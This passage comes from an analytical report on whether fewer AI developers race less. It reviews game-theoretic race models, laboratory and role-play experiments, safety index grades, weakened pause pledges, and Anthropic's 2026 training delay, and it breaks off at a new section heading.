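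Only the most reckless player's choice affects the danger. A more cautious player can therefore loosen its restrictions to match, which improves its chance of winning without adding risk. As a result, all players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on the player that values winning the most, however careful the others would like to be.

Once they are level, any player that goes further adds to the danger. Its incentive to do so is

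α(*N* − 1)π/(*N*(*N* + π))

Here α measures how much a stronger technology improves the odds of winning, and π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If π = 1, a player would gain as much by winning as it would lose in a catastrophe. The higher this expression is, the looser the restrictions the players settle on. With α = 1, it has the following values.

| Value of winning (π) | Two players | Three players | Four players |
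|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.536 |

The algebra shows that adding a third player to a two-player race increases recklessness when π, the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, is above 1. It reduces recklessness when π is below 1 and has no effect when π is exactly 1. For adding a fourth player, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. Recklessness is therefore highest with three players when π is between 1 and 5.

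Having more rivals makes recklessness less rewarding, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat all of them. But it also gives each player a smaller chance of the prize, and so less to lose if a catastrophe ends the contest. Polborn argues that when π is small, players mainly fear the catastrophe itself, and that this fear doesn't shrink as the number of players grows.

Polborn considers it mild to assume that π is below 1. A person with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and a catastrophe over surviving without the prize. Almost everyone would refuse. The assumption seems right for people thinking about their own deaths, but a company weighing only its future profits might behave as if π were much higher. The value for an AI lab depends on who makes its decisions and what they think a catastrophe would be like.

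The effect is modest in any case. In Polborn's numerical example, with π = 0.1 and α = 30, the probability of catastrophe is 42% with two players, 39% with three and 35% with four. With α = 3, the probabilities are 6.7%, 6.1% and 5.2%. The risk depends far more on how decisive a technical lead is (α) than on having one rival more or fewer.

These figures are for the best outcome the players can sustain. There is always another equilibrium in which every player is as reckless as possible, because one cautious player can't make the world any safer while the others ignore the danger.

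### Where the models really disagree

Gan's and Polborn's models are more similar than they look, because the reward for getting ahead changes with the number of rivals in the same way in both. Let π be the prize divided by what a lab keeps if it survives without winning, which is Π/*B* in Gan's notation. A lab in Gan's model then loses κπ(*N* − 1)/(*N*(*N* + π)) by falling behind, which is Polborn's expression with κ in place of α. Gan assumes that Π = 3*B*, so π = 3, which is why three labs race hardest in the version with fixed hazards.

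The models differ on how much danger a lab adds by hurrying. In the main version of Gan's model, a lab that hurries adds one *N*th of the hazard that all *N* labs would add by hurrying together, so a lab with many rivals has little reason to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues get a similar effect because a team's carelessness only matters if that team wins. In Polborn's model, a lab that goes further than everyone else is responsible for all of the extra danger, however many rivals it has.

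Whether having fewer labs reduces risk depends on the kind of danger. The main worry may be that some level of capability is unsafe for anyone to reach, for reasons common to all labs' models. In that case, the most advanced or least restricted model determines the risk, as Polborn assumes, and two labs at that level are about as dangerous as five. If the main worry is accidents that could happen separately at each lab, such as a stolen model or a botched training run, the risks add up and having fewer labs is safer. Both kinds of danger are plausible, and neither is a reason to expect the last two or three labs to be careful.

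### Similar technologies and early release

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, keep the number of firms at two and vary how similar their technologies are. Each firm can release its AI now, or test it privately and decide later. The technology is unsafe with probability λ, and an early release loses money on average because the firm has to pay for some of the harm. If a firm releases early and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps a share *k* > 1/2 of the market even if its rival enters later.

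If private tests are perfect, the two firms would make the most money together by waiting. But each also gains something by going first:

δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½)

In this expression, δ is the weight the firm gives to later profits, and ρ measures how closely the two technologies' risks are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The product of the two middle terms is the chance that both technologies are safe. A head start is only useful in that case, because if the rival's technology is unsafe, its tests will keep it off the market and the firm will have no competitor. The more closely the risks are related, the more likely it is that both technologies are safe if one is, which makes going first more valuable.

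Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and that a safe one earns the firm 1 in each period while an unsafe one costs it 1. Releasing early then loses an average of 0.2 for a firm that does so alone, or 0.1 each if both firms do and share the market. With *k* = 0.9 and δ = 1, releasing first is worth 0.064 if the firms' risks are unrelated and 0.16 if they are identical. Firms with unrelated risks will wait, because 0.064 is less than either loss. If the risks are identical, each firm will wait if it expects the other to wait, and release early if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by fear of missing out.

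Similarity can instead delay releases when private tests are poor. If one firm's release will reveal whether both technologies are safe, each may wait for the other to release first, and the two may release later than would be best for them jointly. Choi and colleagues find that a race becomes more likely as the value of a head start rises, but that a high enough risk stops anyone from releasing early. They leave out how much the firms invest in safety, which is a large part of the other models.

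Licensing-and-hiring deals could make AI developers' technologies more alike. The hiring firm acquires a team's methods along with its members, and under a non-exclusive licence like Poolside's, several developers could use the same tools. But AI researchers were already moving between labs and reading each other's papers, so the deals may add little to the similarity that already exists.

### What a deal changes in these models

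Most of these results about the number of labs come from adding or removing a lab identical to the others. The absorbed labs differed from the leaders, and their researchers kept working. A deal can remove a trailing lab, make one of the remaining labs richer, or turn a weaker firm into a closer rival, and a model that only lowers *N* leaves out these differences.

The 2013 model can rank the teams. Suppose everyone knows that three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and that enmity is 1. The leader's safety level equals its lead over the second lab, so the chance of disaster is 1 minus that lead. The next table shows what happens if one of the weaker labs closes or a larger rival hires its team.

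| What happens | Leader's advantage over second place | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 70% |
| The weakest lab closes | 0.3 | 70% |
| The weakest lab's team joins the leader and raises it to 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The weakest lab's team joins the second lab and raises it to 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The second lab closes | 0.6 | 40% |

In three of these cases, the weakest of the three labs disappears, leaving two. The risk stays the same, falls or rises depending on where that lab's team goes.

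Google's deal with Character.AI was probably closest to the case where the team joins the leader, since Google was at or near the front. Microsoft's deal with Inflection was an attempt to build a rival to the leading labs, so it could raise the risk in this model, although Microsoft's first in-house AI model was too far behind to put much pressure on them. Nvidia and Poolside were both behind the leaders, and combining them makes little difference unless Nvidia catches up.

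A closer rival isn't always bad, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. If the danger is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader pauses at some point and the follower races to catch up. Once they are level, both can pause until safety research catches up, because if either broke away, the other would soon race after it. If the danger is low, both always race. A deal that speeds up a trailing firm does no harm in this model until that firm passes the leader.

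The effect of a closer rival depends partly on whether the firms can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, with no chance to reassure or retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh more realistically let firms respond continuously, but their model assumes firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, as AI labs often do.

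The fixed-pool model best describes a deal that makes a surviving developer richer, because the absorbed lab's resources stay in the industry. But a deal can also enlarge the pool of resources. Poolside's researchers had lost the cluster they needed to keep up, and at Nvidia they work for the company that makes the chips. The industry has one fewer independent lab, but that lab's researchers may be able to train larger models than before. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that brings AGI closer but makes it safer only if the market is below the critical size.

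The effect of losing a developer also depends on how many there were to begin with. Five developers had a public model within six months of the best in December 2026. Gan's main version implies that losing one of five equal competitors would have no effect on racing. The alternative version implies a somewhat lower total risk, and Polborn's model implies slightly more recklessness unless π is above 11. None of these changes is large. The models give much more reason to care about a deal that leaves two developers at the front instead of three, or one instead of two. None of the four known deals with general-purpose model developers did that.

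None of the models accounts for a losing lab's option to sell its team. Founders who expect a large company to pay billions for their researchers have less to fear from falling behind, so they may feel less pressure to cut corners. In Gan's formula, if a lab that misses the prize can expect a deal worth half of *B*, the prize for winning is effectively smaller, the losers keep more, and the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to about 6.1%. The prospect of a deal could therefore reduce racing even among labs that never make one. It could also increase the number of labs by attracting more founders and investors, who would lose less if they failed.

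## What experiments show about rivalry, risk and the number of players

Mathematical models of AI races assume that each lab works out its best move. Experiments can show what people do when they face similar choices for real money, although the sums are small and the players don't run AI companies. The experiment most like an AI race always had two players, so it can't show what happens when a competitor disappears. Economists have varied the number of competitors many times, but in games about pricing or about cooperation in general.

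### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants. Each played a company racing a single competitor to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

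Only the winner risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had always played Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that chance.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Choosing Unsafe can raise a player's expected earnings even when the maximum risk is 90%. If the race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules, and the rival always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe will tie and earn 59 points. A single Unsafe move breaks the tie and carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so it raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points.

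Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a regression that controlled for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

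Fernández Domingos and Han's more interesting results come from analyses they had not planned in advance. Players tended to copy their rivals. After playing Safe, a player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. For example, a player who would otherwise have switched half the time would do so about 65% of the time. In the type of regression they had preregistered, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

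The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third, but the effect was significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Players who had just played Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to do so again when they were further ahead.

The rules also gave trailing players an unusual reason to choose Unsafe moves. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could collect the higher pay for Unsafe moves at no risk. In reality, a trailing AI lab that cuts corners can still cause an accident. The setback rule also leaves out the danger that matters most in the race models, a catastrophe at one lab that harms everyone, so players had no reason to fear a rival's carelessness except that it might make them lose the race.

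### Markets with two to five sellers

In the standard market experiment, each player runs a firm and decides how much to produce. The more the firms produce in total, the lower the price. Their combined profit is highest if they all limit production, but each can earn more by raising its own production while the others limit theirs. The players usually can't talk, so they can only collude tacitly, by producing less and hoping the others will follow.

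Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. They found some collusion with two firms. Markets with three firms tended to produce the equilibrium output expected without collusion. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive, and some produced nearly as much as they would have under perfect competition.

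Later work mostly agrees. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the earlier literature with two new experiments on 368 people and found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. This held even when the firms were unequal, as AI developers are. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth gave firms more time to learn to trust each other by running markets for 1,200 rounds, but only the pairs learned to collude, and none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

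However, adding a firm to a standard market also changes how much each firm can gain by colluding or cheating. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) separated this effect from that of the number of firms itself, using an experiment with 360 people. In the standard design, firms produced 1.02 times the equilibrium output in markets of two and 1.30 times in markets of four. Hanaki and Masiliūnas then made each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total output, which kept the incentives the same whatever the number of firms. Average output then barely changed with the number of firms, at 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 times the equilibrium level with two, three and four firms.

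Individual firms still behaved differently in small markets. In two-firm markets, each firm kept its output low enough to count as collusive in an average of 5.8 of the 20 rounds, compared with 3.0 in four-firm markets. But firms in the smaller markets also chose very high output more often, and the two tendencies cancelled out. Merely reversing the numbers that labelled the options affected average output more than the number of firms did, which is a good reason not to read too much into small differences between laboratory markets.

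Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also held the incentives constant, but found that group size had a large effect. They put 142 people into groups of two, three, four, six and nine for a series of games that lasted about a minute each. In the main version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Everyone earned points at a rate of 14 if they all cooperated and 10 if nobody did. With the most favourable payoffs, a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator earned 6, regardless of group size. Across all the payoffs they tried, average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine.

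Pairs and groups of three got better at cooperating during the experiment, but groups of four or more didn't, and they hardly ever got everyone to cooperate at once. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each of the other players has an 80% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them do is 80% in a pair, 51% in a group of four and 17% in a group of nine. Cooperating therefore gets riskier as the group grows, even when the rewards stay the same.

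The two studies' results may differ because players had different kinds of choices. In another version of their game, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let players choose any level of cooperation from none to full. Cooperation was much lower overall, and each additional player reduced it by only about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 5 in the yes-or-no game. Hanaki and Masiliūnas had also let firms choose among 17 levels of output. The number of players may therefore matter most when players face a yes-or-no choice about whether to cooperate. If the same is true of AI, having fewer developers would help them keep a simple rule, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, more than it would help them keep a vague promise to take enough care.

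### How far price-fixing resembles an agreement on safety

Sellers who want high prices and developers who want time for safety work have a similar problem. Each group does better if everyone shows restraint, but each member is tempted to leave the restraint to the others. A larger group has more members who might cheat. However, several differences make it risky to apply the market results directly to AI.

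Developers can talk to each other, although competition law limits what they can agree. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared markets in which sellers could and couldn't communicate. Communication raised profits whatever the number of sellers, and it helped most in medium-sized markets. Presumably two sellers can often collude without talking, while large groups struggle even when they can talk. So if four sellers who can't communicate fail to collude, that is weak evidence that four developers couldn't reach an agreement.

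Keeping the agreement might be harder for developers. Sellers in Hanaki and Masiliūnas's markets could look up what every firm had produced in the previous round, but a lab can't easily see how thoroughly a rival tests its models. A seller who cheats also faces the same competitors again, and they can retaliate by lowering their prices. That threat is a much weaker deterrent for a lab that expects one breakthrough to put it permanently ahead.

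Sellers keep the extra profit from a price-fixing deal, while most of the benefit of avoiding an AI disaster would go to people outside the labs. Developers therefore have less to gain from a safety agreement than sellers have from colluding. But governments prosecute price-fixing, whereas they could choose to enforce a safety agreement, and none of these experiments included a government that wanted the players to cooperate.

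If the market results do carry over, losing one of the five developers counted earlier as within six months of the best model would probably matter little, because tacit cooperation has generally failed with four sellers as well as with five. A fall from three developers to two would be much more likely to make tacit cooperation work.

### Role-played AI races

Some researchers use role-playing games, which are less tightly controlled than laboratory experiments but can include governments, spying and diplomacy. In one, Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play the United States and China, and two others play large technology companies. Each turn, a team decides what AI research to fund and can take two other actions of its own invention, such as negotiating a treaty or stealing a rival's research. Teams can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides the outcome, often with the help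 of dice.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When all research was public, the companies almost always started racing. They tended to neglect safety until near the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, but usually at least one team broke the agreement.

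No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game where it came up. This is surprising because many players worked on AI or were training to do so, and already knew about the dangers. But players who know that the game is about to end, and that nobody will really die, have little reason to wait.

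The observation about public research seems to conflict with Gan's result that labs slow down if they all publish their findings immediately. In the role-play, publication kept the companies close together, but each still hoped to make the next advance first. Real publication would probably have some of both effects, depending on how large a lead a lab could gain before it had to share its work.

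Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstated the evidence when it reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The patterns come from what three facilitators remembered, and those facilitators also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Players mostly came through word of mouth from groups already interested in AI and its risks, so many of them probably expected a race before they played. The designers also wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless the governments acted early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and designed the game mainly to teach people about AI risks.

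The games are also poor evidence about the effect of the number of developers, because the standard version always had four teams. The designers tried adding other actors in early, less structured games, and found that those who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it made little difference to the outcome. This is consistent with the idea that losing a lab well behind the frontier changes the race less than losing one of the leaders.

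### The gap between rivals

How close the players are may matter at least as much as how many there are. In the nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who is level with a Safe rival can expect to gain about 40 points from a single Unsafe move. With the same number of players and the same risk, a player who starts one step ahead wins by playing Safe throughout and earns 109 points, while one Unsafe move lowers the expected total to about 99.

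People's choices followed this logic only loosely, as the mixed results on falling behind show. Their tendency to copy a rival's Unsafe moves is somewhat better evidence that close competition can spread risk-taking. The role-play facilitators also saw second-placed teams become dangerous when the leader was about to win. But none of these researchers deliberately varied the gap between players while keeping their number fixed, so the case that close competition increases risk-taking rests more on the incentives than on observed behaviour.

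A better experiment for judging licensing-and-hiring deals would start with three players at different points in a race. Partway through, the player in last place would drop out and give some of its progress to one of the other two. If the remaining players took more risks when the help went to the second-place player than when it went to the leader, the choice of hiring firm would affect risk-taking, as well as the loss of a lab.

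## Whether developers have raced less since the deals began

AI development did not clearly slow after 2024, and companies did not clearly put more effort into safety. At least one of these would be expected if the deals left fewer developers and fewer developers race less. Instead, developers have sped up, and several have weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic delayed training a model in late 2026, but its stated reasons had nothing to do with having fewer rivals. However, the number of frontier developers rose over the same years, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if the number fell.

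### The pace of new models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o 14 months later, with one upgrade, GPT-4 Turbo, in between. After GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it released at least four more versions in less than a year, up to GPT-6.2 Astra. Competitors also released new models, and *AISN #77*, a July newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered ones from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta.

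Release dates are a crude measure of pace, because a company can call a small improvement a new version or keep a finished model to itself. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

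In November 2026 OpenAI published a more direct measure, its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reported the loss as the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between for the next token.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All the scores came from one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%.

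That looks like an intensifying race, but it probably exaggerates the change. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may have fixed the problem in the spring of 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of compute available, which would make the earlier slow period the exception.

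OpenAI was certainly making progress before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's sample of code was also small, and a change in how its models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison with its oldest models.

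Broader measures show a smaller acceleration that began earlier. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, starting around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024, one commentator found that the rate of improvement at the frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025.

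A new training method that OpenAI adopted first explains the frontier's acceleration much better than the deals do. The first three deals took place between March and August 2024, just before the acceleration, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that they made developers race harder. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both lost the same three potential rivals, and if that loss had caused the acceleration, it would be odd for one company to respond about a year before the other.

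### Testing times and promises to pause

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, but automated tests are less likely to catch a danger that nobody thought to write a test for, and a short deadline leaves less time to find one by chance.

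In 2026 some of the pressure for longer testing came from the US government. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess its capabilities, according to Hiscott and colleagues. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models over national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. A delay made at the government's request is not evidence that a company faces less pressure from its rivals.

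Companies' safety frameworks give a better idea of how they think about rivals. These published policies set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Sabina Nong, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for binding AI rules, on the recent changes. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds. Under its newest policy, Nong said, "they're only going to consider such pauses if their competitors do the same". OpenAI's promise now depends on its rivals in a similar way, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their promises to pause unilaterally.

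The change was a little less abrupt than this account makes it sound. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, but it would have to confirm that the rival had done this, judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and still protect its models better than the rival did.

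The number of developers matters under a clause like OpenAI's because one careless rival is enough to trigger it. If a developer has four rivals, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 34%. With three rivals, it is 27%. A deal that removes a rival could therefore make the remaining developers less likely to weaken their safeguards, but only if that rival was capable of building such a model.

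The promises have weakened since the deals began. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarised the institute's findings in much the same way as Nong. The weaker promises count against the idea that the deals relieved the pressure to race, though the companies could have had other motives for weakening them. A promise to stop at some level of capability doesn't restrict a company until a model reaches that level, and in 2026 models were getting close.

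### Safety grades at hiring firms and independent labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison between hiring firms and other developers. In the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table gives overall grades for seven of the companies and their grades in three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that is more capable than people.

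| Company | Made a licensing-and-hiring deal? | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | No | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, Google with Character.AI | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | Yes, with Scale AI | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | No | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F | F |

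The two highest-rated companies are standalone labs, but so are two of the three lowest-rated. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports index scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The standalone labs' scores differ from each other far more than Google DeepMind's differs from OpenAI's, so independence by itself seems a poor predictor of safety practice.

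The grades haven't changed much either. In December 2025 the same three companies led with a C+ or a C (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI by July 2025 (Hardin, 2025), about a year after the Character.AI deal, but nothing connects the two events. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The index can't show whether the hired teams moved to companies with stronger or weaker practices. It apparently leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which hired three of the four teams that had been building general-purpose models. It also never graded the absorbed labs, because its first edition appeared in December 2024, after the first three labs had lost their teams.

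The Character.AI team probably moved to a company with stronger safety practices. A lawsuit filed two months after the deal alleged that one of the startup's chatbots had contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old boy earlier that year. Google, which was also a defendant, had far more safety staff and a published framework for dangerous capabilities. But protecting teenagers from a chatbot is different from controlling a frontier model, so Character.AI's record with teenagers is weak evidence of how it would have handled a frontier model.

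Mistral is the closest available comparison for Inflection, which would probably have become a similar kind of company if it had stayed independent. Mistral failed the index. If Inflection had developed the same way, its researchers might well be working under weaker safety practices than they now have at Microsoft, but this is a guess because Microsoft has no grade. The institute also relies on public documents and a survey, and a small company has fewer people to write policies and answer questionnaires. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the top three might do well because they are the richest and have been working on this for longest. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because Meta and xAI are also rich and aren't in the top three.

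### Anthropic's training delay

The main case of restraint since the deals began is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for AI legislation and included the delay among the steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. According to the passage posted on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

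Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted Anthropic's six-week training delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

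A shorter wait could achieve more if it came before a developer used each new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days at that point. If that rule stayed in force as AI took over AI research, Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The effect is larger because the wait would apply to every new model and would slow the AI systems doing the research. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these figures come from one forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but the order of the results seems reasonable.

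Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter under the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. The unreleased November model fits that suspicion well. Another commenter replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone inside the company would probably reveal it. Both could be partly right, because a company that has decided to wait will naturally choose a time when waiting does little to slow its work.

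Even a delay with little downside is some evidence that a developer can hold back in a close race. Anthropic waited without its rivals agreeing to do the same, which is more than its newest policy requires on Nong's reading. But Anthropic had the best public model at the time, and a leading company can delay six weeks more easily than one trying to catch up. This matches the mathematical models in which a lone careful lab can slow down but doesn't slow the whole field much.

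Amodei also describes how competition can improve safety. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" depends on several employers wanting the same researchers, so a deal that removes an employer could weaken it slightly. The evidence is Amodei's own experience. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

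### Whether "race" is the right word

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line. They also argue that a brief lead brings little lasting advantage, since users switch easily between models. Their argument is mainly about the United States and China, but much of it applies to companies.

A developer that takes the lead can also help its competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining much about how it worked. Other companies still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson list poaching researchers as another way that knowledge spreads, which makes the licensing-and-hiring deals one of the ways developers catch up with each other.

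If they are right, a short interval between releases may reflect ordinary business competition, as it does with phones. The number of developers would also matter less for safety, because labs in the mathematical models are reckless because the winner gets a big prize. If the prize in Gan's formula is cut to a tenth of its assumed size, the smallest safety benefit for which three labs would accept a month's delay falls from 8.3% to 2.1%.

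But companies act on what they believe about the prize. Arbel and Tokson make a similar point about governments, warning that talk of a race can create one. Applied to companies, their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself, which could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one. They doubt this will happen, because returns on research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still limit progress. But according to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. "Race" becomes a better description the closer companies think they are to automating their own research, and by late 2026 several thought they were close.

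### What else changed after 2024

The effect of the deals would be very hard to isolate even if everyone agreed on how to measure racing. Most of the absorbed labs were already behind, and a company has little reason to race less when it loses a rival it wasn't watching. Microsoft, for one, had paid little attention to Inflection as a competitor.

Meanwhile, other developers reached the frontier. Chinese labs also kept up, so an American company that lost a domestic rival still had Moonshot and others close behind. The deals may have left slightly fewer frontier developers than there would otherwise have been, but the total still rose, so this period can't show directly what happens when it falls. If anything, the faster pace fits the view that having more developers leads to more racing, although better technology could have caused both the rise in developers and the faster pace.

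AI itself has also sped up the work. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. That lets every developer move faster, even if none feels more pressure from its rivals. It also makes version numbers and testing times harder to compare with those of 2023, since a team with good AI tools can build and test more in a week.

Any effect of the deals on pace would be tiny beside these changes. If the deals had slowed progress at the frontier by 5%, the rate of improvement in 2024 would have risen to 1.9 times its earlier level instead of doubling, and no available measure is precise enough to detect the difference. A 5% speedup would be equally hard to detect. The record since 2024 is therefore compatible with a small effect in either direction, or none. The deals are unlikely to have reduced racing much, because the other changes would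 have had to outweigh that effect while companies were also withdrawing their promises to pause.

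## Attempts by developers to agree on safety and pace

AI developers have made several joint safety commitments since 2023. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company can break most of them without legal penalty. In September 2026 some companies asked for permission to slow down together, and the Trump administration reacted with suspicion. Government policy seems to have shaped these agreements more than the number of developers did.

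### Why a smaller group should find it easier to agree

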